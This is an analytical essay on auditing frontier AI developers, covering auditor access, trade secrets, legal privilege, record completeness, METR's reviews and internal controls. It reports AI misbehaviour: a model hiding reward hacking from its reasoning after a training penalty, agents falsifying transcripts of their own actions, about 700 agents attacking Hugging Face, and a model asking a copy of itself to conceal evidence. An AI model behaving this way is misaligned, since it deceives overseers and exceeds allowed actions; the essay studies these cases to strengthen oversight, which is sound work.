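- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, and often the ability to fine-tune.
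- White-box access covers the weights, the internal states, the training data and the developer's own test findings.

The report came from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The taskforce drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. It looked only at access to models, so its scale doesn't cover minutes or interviews. An auditor could examine every weight and still not know why management approved the release. For the Illinois audit, which is mainly about whether a developer kept to its framework, test logs and minutes will probably matter more than weights.

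### The limits of black-box testing

The best-known argument for deeper access is *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. At the time, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on prompts and answers. Casper and his colleagues pointed out that testers can try only a limited number of prompts, and that their choices reflect their own assumptions. Testers may also misjudge why a model behaved as it did, because they don't know how the developer built it. They called for white-box access and for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training methods, documentation and internal test results.

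The principle has gained support since then. Under the EU Code of Practice, external evaluators' access must be "sufficient" and, where appropriate, include internal components and versions of the model without safeguards. But Hurel and colleagues note that "sufficient access" has no agreed definition. The UK government reported in September 2025 that evaluators struggled to get the information they needed, and in 2026 the RUSI taskforce found that access decisions were still ad hoc.

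Casper's argument seems right for claims about what a model can do, since a handful of prompts can show that a model has an ability but can hardly show that it lacks one. The argument is less persuasive as a reason to require access to weights in every audit. To check which version the testers used, an auditor needs a log and a way to identify the released model, but doesn't need to examine the internals of either version.

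Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives testers far more to read than they had in 2024. This text is useful only if it is a reasonably accurate account of what the model is doing, and that depends on how the developer trained the model.

### How a training penalty can hide shortcuts

During training, a model earns rewards for work that passes a check. It may learn to pass the check without doing the work, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. A reader can often catch it in the model's written reasoning, which tends to include the shortcut.

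Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of the text. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's safety report:

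- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see what an auditor would have made of this, suppose that the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, it took 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. An auditor who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have seen a fall from 888 to about 801, while the silent ones roughly quadrupled. (The 26% refers to features of solutions, not to confirmed hacks, so these counts are only illustrative.)

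An auditor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have been even more impressed and reported a large improvement in a model that was getting worse. Although the words would all have been genuine model outputs, the auditor could not have interpreted them correctly without knowing about the penalty, which only the training history could reveal.

There is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grading system could no longer see the reasoning. However, the affected run was small and, according to Google, "not part of any production model," so the effect might differ in a full-scale model. Google's statement is a management assertion, which an auditor could check only with records of which training runs contributed to the released model.

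Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and gave this case as an example of why. The penalty here was accidental, so an auditor who read only a written policy against such penalties would not have found it. The auditor would need the grading system's settings for each relevant run, including what input the system received, and the log of any changes. A developer could supply these without handing over the training data.

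How far an auditor can trust a model's written reasoning depends not only on its training history but also on how well the model can control what that reasoning shows. Cheng notes that Google's earlier model Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, but that nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. An auditor may therefore need to run a newer test on an older model, which is possible only if the developer has kept the model and still grants access.

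### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors can be more confident in their conclusions when they have more access. The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues describe this relationship for whole audits, including access to the organization's records and staff.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | Weeks to a few months | Limited assurance |
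| 2 | The company's risks as a whole, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Months or longer | Reasonable assurance |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions | Several years | Higher than level 2 |
| 4 | The same range, under continuous verification | Ongoing | Enough to rule out material deception |

In the earlier example, the safety team reported a score of 31%, while the research team's contractor had got 58% from a near-copy of the model. A level 1 auditor would deal mainly with the safety team and would probably never hear of the contractor. A level 2 auditor would also look at other teams. Brundage and colleagues recommend access to records of how a company allocates its computing power, which might show that the research team had run a large test on a version of the model. A level 4 auditor should discover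 the result even if someone had deleted the log.

Brundage and colleagues chose level 1 as the baseline because it matches the best of current practice, so developers and auditors already know how to do it. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires them to share much more with auditors but does not depend on new technology. Companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and early pilots to make levels 3 and 4 feasible.

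A baseline that matches the best existing practice would be a real change for developers that currently show outsiders very little, even if it may seem unambitious, and the number of qualified auditors limits how fast anyone can go further. The greater danger is that readers will mistake a level 1 report for a level 2 report. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level, which helps, but many readers will probably notice only that the company passed.

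The Illinois Act sets no level, but it requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which looks closer to level 2. An auditor would find it hard to do that assessment well by studying a single system and trusting the company's account of everything else.

How often an auditor has access matters as well as how deep that access is. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An auditor who visits once a year can still judge things that change slowly, such as how a committee works. For a model that changes every month, the auditor would need automated access between visits, or at least notice of major changes.

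### Trade secrets

Developers have serious reasons to resist giving auditors this access. Some of what auditors want to see would be valuable to a competitor or dangerous if misused, and each additional person with access adds some risk. Developers may need secrecy to protect trade secrets, prevent the theft of model weights, protect national security or preserve legal privilege, and these concerns justify different restrictions.

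A developer's training methods may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to work out, and a competitor could use a good description of them without copying any files. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk for "capability reconstruction," which means learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. They rate evaluation results as a medium risk.

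Confidentiality agreements only partly solve this problem, because an auditor that works for several developers can't forget what it learned at the last one. The taskforce suggests approving access only for people who need it, dividing sensitive information into compartments, and adding contract terms that prohibit competing uses of that information. Large accounting firms have long audited direct competitors under similar rules.

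An auditor can also request only the information it needs. To find out whether a penalty reached the model's reasoning, it needs the grading system's settings but not the developer's recipe for mixing training data. For some questions, the auditor could send a query to run on the developer's computers and receive only the answer. The auditor should write the query and choose the records it covers, because otherwise the answer is just another assertion by the developer.

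Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize or analyse files too sensitive to share directly. This could work well for a million internal messages that no human team would read anyway. But if the developer supplies the AI and its instructions, the auditor has to trust the developer about both. The auditor should at least be able to pick some of the original files at random and compare them with the summary, perhaps in a secure room.

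Trade secrets are a good reason to control who sees training methods and how, but not to withhold the fact that a penalty existed.

### Theft of weights

Weights are the most valuable thing a developer has, because someone who steals them needs only computing power to run the model and perhaps a little fine-tuning to remove its refusals. Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as a high theft risk. They consider write access the most dangerous kind overall, because an intruder could use it to change the model's behaviour or insert a hidden trigger.

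The taskforce gives the example of Meta, which in February 2023 distributed its LLaMA model to approved external researchers without restricting access to the underlying software and weights. The full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Developers can fairly cite this as a warning, but Meta had let the weights leave its control, which an audit almost never requires.

An auditor can work with weights that stay on the developer's premises. The taskforce's safeguards include:

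- secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of hardware that process data without exposing it to the rest of the system;
- environments that block the export of files;
- security screening for staff, and hardware keys for logging in;
- logs of each session, and credentials that expire automatically.

The auditor can fine-tune a copy of the model in a sealed environment, and the developer can destroy the copy afterwards. If the auditor only wants to know whether the released model is the one the testers used, it can compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor would need assurance that the developer calculated both hashes from the real files, but it wouldn't need to take the weights anywhere.

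Black-box access carries some risk too, because an attacker can train a copycat model on a large number of the model's answers. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with its models. But ordinary paying customers can also try this, so an auditor with a similar account adds little risk.

The safeguards have a drawback that the taskforce doesn't discuss. If the developer logs every file that an auditor opens, it can work out what the auditor suspects and prepare an explanation or do something worse. One remedy would be to store the logs with a third party and let the developer see them only if there were signs of a security breach.

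The risk ratings are indicative and rest on expert judgement, published research and known incidents. Some of the attacks are still hypothetical. Even so, a taskforce that included people from frontier developers and had Google's support chose to match protections to the particular risk rather than impose blanket restrictions. That is some evidence that the risk of theft is manageable, at least for read access in a controlled setting.

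### National security

Some audit evidence could help an attacker directly, such as the prompts that got a model to give useful advice on a pathogen or a list of weaknesses in the developer's network. If a government took part in the tests, some results may also be classified, and an auditor without a security clearance can't lawfully see them.

The usual proposal for protecting secrets is to use vetted staff. The RUSI taskforce suggests tiers of access that depend on an evaluator's clearance or task, and Brundage and colleagues would let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict agreement. The lead auditor should probably be one of them, because Illinois requires that person to sign the report and certify its results. A lead auditor without access would be uncomfortable certifying a result on the word of a colleague who isn't allowed to explain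 it.

Requiring clearances shrinks an already small pool of auditors, usually excludes foreigners, and gives the government some control over who may examine a company that might be one of its suppliers. These are reasons to require them only for material that needs that protection.

Most audit evidence doesn't need to be secret. Publishing the date of a release meeting, or a researcher's complaint that nobody had time to finish the tests, wouldn't endanger national security. Even when a test is dangerous, the auditor can report that the model completed 58% of the tasks without publishing them. An attacker might learn from the score that the model is worth stealing or misusing, but the public also learns that the developer's safeguards matter. A developer that publicly relies on a low score has a weak case for withholding a high one as too dangerous to disclose.

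### Legal privilege

A US company that shows legal advice to its auditor can waive attorney-client privilege, and a confidentiality agreement usually doesn't prevent this. A developer that gave its auditor unedited minutes might later have to give the same pages to someone suing it. The RUSI safeguards, such as a secure room, protect against theft but offer little help against a court order.

Attorney-client privilege is probably the hardest of the four problems to solve by clever arrangement, but it covers less than companies sometimes suggest. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. A developer can therefore withhold a lawyer's privileged memo about whether a release was lawful and still give the auditor the test result that worried the lawyer, which isn't privileged.

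The developer can black out legal advice in meeting minutes and leave the rest. It should also give the auditor a list of what it withheld, with the date, author, recipients and general subject of each item, as parties in US lawsuits already do. The auditor can then check whether the pattern of withholding looks ordinary. If every discussion of the 58% result was withheld as legal advice, the auditor can ask why.

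A company may also run an investigation through its lawyers so that it can claim legal protection against disclosing the findings, but courts don't always allow this. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that its lawyers had commissioned from a consultant about a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. A developer could avoid most disputes over this protection by keeping two documents, an engineering account for the auditor and a legal analysis for itself.

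Congress could reduce the risk further by letting developers give privileged documents to AI auditors without waiving the privilege against anyone else, much as federal law already lets banks do with their supervisors. A state could do less, because federal courts apply their own privilege rules to federal claims. The access and redaction clauses of the Illinois Act don't mention privilege. A court would probably not read such general clauses as abolishing it, so developers in Illinois will withhold some legal advice, and their auditors will have to decide whether the remaining material is enough for the audit.

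### Notes and working papers in Illinois

Illinois gives the auditor broad access but lets the developer control the conditions. To protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials."

This could make it difficult to write a defensible report. International Standard on Auditing 230 requires working papers that would let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the work, evidence and conclusions. US standards for financial audits contain much the same test. An auditor who reads the contractor's log in a secure room and leaves with nothing can't meet it. If the developer later replaces the log or disputes what was in it, the auditor can rely only on memory.

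The Illinois Act gives the auditor a good argument against a complete ban on notes. It allows "restrictions," which can mean limits as easily as prohibition, and it requires audits to be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards. It also exempts an auditor's "work papers, notes, or derivative documents" from public-records requests if the state obtains them, so the legislature evidently expected auditors to have such papers.

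The auditor could probably document its findings in two sets of papers. The detailed notes and copies would stay on the developer's premises, in storage that neither side can open alone. The auditor would take away an index with the title, date and hash of each document, and a short description of what it showed, with the trade secrets left out. If a dispute arose, anyone with access to the storage could check whether a document still matched its hash.

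Section 10 requires the developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, but sets no such period for the evidence behind the report. The auditor should therefore agree on a retention period for that evidence before starting work. If the developer refuses to allow any usable record, the auditor should report the refusal as a scope limitation.

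### Redacted reports in Illinois

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions." It must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit.

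The grounds for redaction are slightly narrower than the grounds for security protocols because they don't include confidential business information. A developer can make the auditor read a commercially sensitive document in a locked room, but it can't black out the resulting finding unless the contents amount to a trade secret or fit another ground. For example, a developer normally couldn't redact an embarrassing delay in testing.

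The developer makes the first decision about what to redact, though, and readers can't check it. Suppose the auditor reports that the developer substantially complied, and the developer then blacks out two pages on material deviations, citing public safety. That reason might be good, but the redaction might also hide the fact that the developer released a model above its own threshold. The auditor could help by stating whether the redactions change what a reader would conclude, in a part of the report that the developer has no grounds to redact. The Act doesn't require this.

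The state may also be limited to a redacted report. If the agency or the Attorney General asks for the report, the Act grants access "with redactions," on the same grounds. But the Act also exempts from public-records requests any unredacted version that the agency or the Attorney General has, which suggests that the state can sometimes get the full report. The best reading seems to be that an ordinary request gets only the redacted copy, but a developer may hand over the full report voluntarily, or the Attorney General can obtain it in an investigation or a lawsuit. No court has considered this question.

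The Attorney General may have some power to challenge excessive redaction. The Illinois General Assembly's May 2026 amendment set a penalty for large developers that fail to publish or transmit a "compliant document," and a report with unnecessary redactions arguably isn't compliant. To prove that, the Attorney General would normally have to know what was redacted. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Illinois could require that its Attorney General also receive the full report without making it public, because the Act already contains an exemption from public-records requests.

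## How an auditor can tell whether the record is complete

A record is accurate if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing relevant is missing from it. An auditor can test accuracy by choosing an entry and comparing it with the facts. Completeness is harder to test because the auditor can't choose an entry that is missing. In the running example, every log that the safety team gave the auditor was accurate, but the record was incomplete because the contractor's 58% result was in another team's folder.

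Completeness also depends on what the record is supposed to cover. If the auditor asked for all tests of the released model, the safety team's record was arguably complete without the contractor's testing, which was done on a close variant. So the auditor should first settle the scope in writing, including what counts as a close variant.

### Why a random sample can't find missing records

Suppose a company recorded 4,000 incidents in a year, 40 of them serious. The auditor can't read them all, so it draws 300 at random. If a list has N records and K of them are serious, the chance that a sample of n contains no serious record is

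P = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^K

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the approximation on the right, each serious record has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample, and all K must be left out for the auditor to see none. For the full list, the chance of this is 0.925^40, or about 4%, so the auditor has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one serious incident.

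Now suppose the company removes some of the serious incidents before it hands over the list.

| Serious incidents removed | Records on the list | Serious records on the list | Chance that a sample of 300 contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 40 | 4% |
| 36 | 3,964 | 4 | 73% |
| 40 | 3,960 | 0 | 100% |

If 36 of the 40 serious incidents are missing, the auditor would have to read about 2,150 records to bring the chance of finding none back down to 4%. Even if it read all 3,964 remaining records, it would conclude that about one incident in a thousand was serious, when the true figure is one in a hundred. If all 40 are missing, no sample will find one.

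Sampling entries from a list can show whether those entries are accurate, but not whether others are missing. To find missing entries, financial auditors start with evidence from another source and check whether the event it describes is on the list. Suppose a company has had 40 serious incidents and removed 36 from its list, and the auditor learns of three of the 40 from customer complaints. The chance that all three are still on the list is 4/40 × 3/39 × 2/38, or about 1 in 2,500.

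That calculation assumes that customers are as likely to complain about a removed incident as about a listed one. A company that is hiding incidents would probably leave the ones customers know about on the list, so the auditor's real odds of finding a missing incident are worse. But checking three complaints is much quicker than checking 300 records, and a single missing incident is enough to put the whole list in doubt.

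### Tamper-evident records

A record is better evidence if someone made it as events happened, before anyone knew which entries would be embarrassing. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification.

The auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the record since it was written. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so if someone deletes or rewrites an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating those hashes. To guard against this, the company can deposit the latest hash with an outsider every day. The outsider learns nothing about the contents, but the company can no longer secretly rewrite anything more than a day old.

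This protects only what somebody entered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed the gap in a risk report in August 2026. If nobody there had noticed it before April 2026, even a perfectly protected incident log would have had no record of it for eleven months.

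A company's incident list may include everything its monitoring systems caught and still omit incidents they missed. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR published in October, also found a number of vulnerabilities.

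Entries can also be false from the start. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test. Some of them worked on ways to alter the transcripts of their own actions because they believed the test's scorer would read the transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the false entries unchanged. Developers therefore need to collect logs through a system that the model can't write to. METR has since urged companies to treat such systems as security-critical infrastructure.

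### Matching one record against another

Two records of the same activity can expose gaps in each other. An auditor of an AI developer could compare:

- computing logs with the register of training and test runs;
- payments to contractors with the list of outside tests;
- the number of conversations that a model handled with the number that its filters checked;
- incident reports sent to governments with the internal incident list.

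An auditor can compare a developer's register of training and test runs with the chip-hours its computers logged. If the computers logged 50 million chip-hours in a quarter and the register accounts for 46 million, the auditor can ask what used the other four million. The explanation may be ordinary, such as failed jobs or idle reservations, but this comparison would make it hard for a developer to hide a large training run.

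A small test is much easier to miss. The contractor's experiment might have taken 500 chip-hours, or 0.001% of the total, and no auditor will investigate a discrepancy of that size. The payment records are more promising, because the contractor presumably sent an invoice. If the auditor asked what each outside testing contractor had delivered, it could find the 58% result without already suspecting it existed. This wouldn't work for an experiment by the developer's own staff, because they don't send invoices.

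Comparing conversation counts should have revealed Anthropic's filter gap, since 133 million conversations is a large difference. But someone would have had to think of making the comparison, and to count contractors' conversations as well as customers'.

Matching the register against the computing records is most useful when different people or systems produce them. If the research team fills in the register and also labels the computing jobs, it can make the two agree. The auditor should prefer raw logs from the people who run the computers and ask whether the developer also rents computing power elsewhere, because a run on an unlisted cloud account would be missing from both records.

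### Interviews and unannounced requests

Employees know things that were never recorded in a database, and they can explain which of a thousand files matter. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, believes a million documents by themselves are useless to an auditor. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026).

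The auditor can also use interviews to test the written record. It might ask a researcher which result of the past year worried them most and where they wrote it down, then look for that document in the company's material. If it isn't there, the auditor has found a gap from the opposite direction, as with the customer complaints. The auditor should choose at least some interviewees itself and ask each of them who else it should speak to. The research manager who hired the contractor might be named in the second or third conversation.

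However, employees forget, and some will be reluctant to criticize their employer to a stranger. A few may speak only through a protected whistleblowing channel. In a large company, most employees will also know nothing about the missing result, so ten reassuring interviews may add very little evidence that the record is complete.

An unannounced request gives the company less time to alter or remove records. The auditor could ask for a full export of the evaluation database and compare it with the version the company prepared for the audit a month earlier. Similarly, US investment advisers who hold their clients' assets must generally undergo a surprise examination by an independent accountant each year.

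Surprise requests are harder to make at an AI developer, where the auditor may need an escort, a secure room and a temporary account before it can see anything. The auditor should at least note how long each request took and ask for the system's own log of changes made during the wait. A surprise request also can't recover records the company has already deleted or never entered.

### Signed statements from management

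AS 2805, a US standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), covers the letter that a public company's management signs for the auditor of its accounts. The letter must address whether the information given to the auditor is complete. In it, management states that the auditor has had access to all financial records and related data, that the minutes are complete, and that there are no unrecorded transactions. The chief executive and chief financial officer normally sign it.

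The letter is meant to complement other audit procedures. The PCAOB gives the example of dealings with related parties, such as a company that a director owns. Even if the auditor's tests indicate that management disclosed these dealings properly, the auditor should still get a signed statement about them, but can't use it in place of the tests.

The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, says that confirming someone signed off on an internal review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review worked, and that asking management is not enough either. Likewise, a signature from an AI developer's safety committee would give the auditor little evidence of which test results the committee saw.

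In an AI audit, the heads of research, safety testing and security could each sign a version for their own area, confirming that:

- they have given the auditor every test of the released model and its close variants for the dangers named in the framework, whoever ran it;
- they have listed every serious incident they know of, including those still under investigation;
- the computing logs cover all the computers that the company used, including rented ones;
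- they have asked the people who report to them, and can name whom they asked.

The last item works like British company directors' duty to make enquiries, and it might have led the head of research to the contractor's log.

A letter can also go out of date. The PCAOB requires auditors to get an updated letter in some cases, such as when a former client asks them to reissue an old report. AI developers change their models far more often than companies restate their accounts, so an AI auditor could reasonably ask for a new letter with each major release.

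Like the British directors' statement, the letter is more useful against neglect than against fraud. It also removes the excuse that nobody asked.

### METR's assurance checklist for GPT-5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR assessed whether the model could pose a catastrophic risk by acting on its own, for example by greatly speeding up AI research. METR measured how well the model did on software tasks and used AI to search its written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. GPT-5 had about an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes.

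Such a result could mislead in ways that an outside tester can't detect. OpenAI might have had better tools for getting the model to perform well, or might have trained the model in a way that taught it to hide its reasoning. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measurements and monitoring results were not misleading.

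METR measured the model's performance and examined its reasoning directly, but it relied on OpenAI's account of what had happened in training and what OpenAI's own staff had seen. The public couldn't fully judge these assurances. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, wrote on LessWrong that the published report left out the checklist's exact wording and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

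Three months later, METR was more open about the assurances behind its evaluation of a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It published a summary of what OpenAI had asserted, including that:

- no known evidence directly contradicted METR's core results;
- OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically;
- no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

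METR said it had not independently verified these statements and assumed they were true. The assurance about tools and techniques is well designed because it would cover something like the contractor's 58% result. But the word "known" limits it to what the people answering had heard of.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR went further when it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the checklist of ten assumptions that METR sent to Anthropic. One is a general statement of completeness, in which Anthropic was to confirm that it had shared all other information it had that researchers would consider essential for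 judging the model's dangerous abilities. The answers remain confidential.

METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew better could object, and got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. The design was good, but it had produced very little evidence by the time of publication, when METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

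A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. The amount of pressure affects whether an outsider can trust that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, and the people filling in the checklist probably believed it. But an auditor who had simply filed the signed form would have relied on a mistake.

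METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although these estimates were important to its judgment of what the model could do. It recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers. Otherwise, the company's statement that it had found no concerning incidents would be weak evidence that none had occurred, because a company that doesn't look for incidents can truthfully say the same.

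METR could verify a lot about the redactions because it had both the full report and the edited version. It could confirm that the public version marked each redaction where it occurred. It found the redactions justified on balance, and said the only ones material to its assessment concerned computing power and the differences between models. At its suggestion, the public report mentions that Anthropic shared an estimate of the computing power. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the redactions don't conceal a different conclusion.

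But a check of redactions covers only what the company wrote down and then removed. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assessed all five redactions in a report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR considered them reasonable, though it would have changed the label on one. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not review whether those answers should have been in the report.

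Some of what Anthropic disclosed privately affected METR's assessment. For example, Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for any that might reward power-seeking. METR learned in private correspondence that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. A basic human check of those environments had found nothing more worrying than in the rest, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. Anthropic also disclosed privately that one set of experiments on hidden sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments. Financial auditors reason similarly when they find an error in a small sample.

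In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing response as a "no." METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that didn't depend on what Anthropic chose to disclose. The model had been in public use without reports of it automating any key field of research.

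Readers without such access have to assume that the record is complete. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found Anthropic's August 2026 report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." The number of unflattering disclosures in the report makes this easier to believe but doesn't prove it, because a company can admit to many problems and still omit others.

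### Reviews across companies and after an incident

In early 2026, METR ran a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on whether the AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models itself and read their raw reasoning, but it relied heavily on what each company told it about how the company used and monitored its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind, but could not make them highly robust.

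The terms left two gaps in the public record. Companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only where it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability."

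In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to its questionnaire and information on internal incidents for an evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The incidents included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR (2026) found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, but said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A tester who sees a model only before release can't tell whether it misbehaves less or has learned to avoid detection, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

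The Hugging Face investigation in August 2026 came closest to testing whether the record was complete. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the dates and decided which questions were in scope. After the first visit, the investigators asked how OpenAI had put its datasets together. After the second, they pointed out ways in which their data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The final collection had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to an unauthorized message board.

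The findings changed the public account of the attack from one or two agents to about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators could establish what many of those agents did and why because they had the agents' raw reasoning as well as their messages. They could also have checked the messages and reasoning transcripts against each other, since an agent with messages but no transcript suggests a missing file.

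The investigators still took a good deal on trust. METR noted that the datasets lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that there was so much data that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR did not check OpenAI's own report on the incident, which it hadn't seen before publication. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where its report noted otherwise. An investigator with a legal right to the full set of transcripts could have asked for them on the first day, but would still have needed to notice that the first set was incomplete.

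## Internal controls at AI companies

A company can disclose to its auditor only what it knows, and in a large company that depends on internal controls, which are procedures that prevent or detect errors and breaches of the company's own rules. If nobody logs a failed safety test, or the log never reaches the people who answer the auditor's questions, even an honest company will misinform its auditor.

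### A policy, a control and evidence

A rule such as "no release before the dangerous-capability tests are reviewed" is, on its own, a policy, which describes what should happen. Large frontier developers in Illinois will have to publish something similar. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, a framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

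A control is the procedure that carries out the policy. A good one for this rule might work as follows:

1. The testing team files a report, with a hash of the model version it tested.
2. A named reviewer from outside the product team reads the report and either signs an approval or refuses and gives reasons.
3. The software that publishes models looks for a signed approval with a matching hash, and blocks the release if it finds none.
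4. Only the chief executive can override the block, and the written reason goes automatically to the board.

The evidence consists of the records the control produces: reports, dated signatures, the reviewer's questions, and the release software's log of approvals, refusals and overrides.

An auditor of a release-approval control needs to know whether it would work if everyone followed it, and whether people did follow it all year. To check the design, the auditor can read the procedure and use a test copy of the release software to try publishing a dummy model without approval. To check the operation, the auditor should list the year's releases from public announcements and trace each one back to its approval. The auditor can also check when reviewers signed, because one who signed four minutes after receiving a 200-page report probably didn't read it.

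Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest further tests, including looking for documented cases in which the framework stopped or changed a release, and for releases that went ahead despite a recorded, unresolved objection. The first test can be hard to interpret, because a reviewer who has never refused a release may have been careless or may have seen only safe models.

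The control above would still have missed the contractor's 58% result from the running example. The reviewer would have received a truthful report of the safety team's 31% and signed it. The control is badly designed because step 1 covers only one team's tests. The developer could fix this by keeping a single register of dangerous-capability tests across the company and having the head of research confirm before each release that the register is complete.

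Controls can also stop working without anyone noticing, and an auditor who reads only a company's policies may find little wrong. The US credit bureau Equifax had a policy of patching critical software flaws within 48 hours, but in 2017 attackers used a known, unpatched flaw to take data on about 148 million people. A US House committee found that a device for inspecting the affected system's traffic had been inactive for 19 months because a security certificate had expired.

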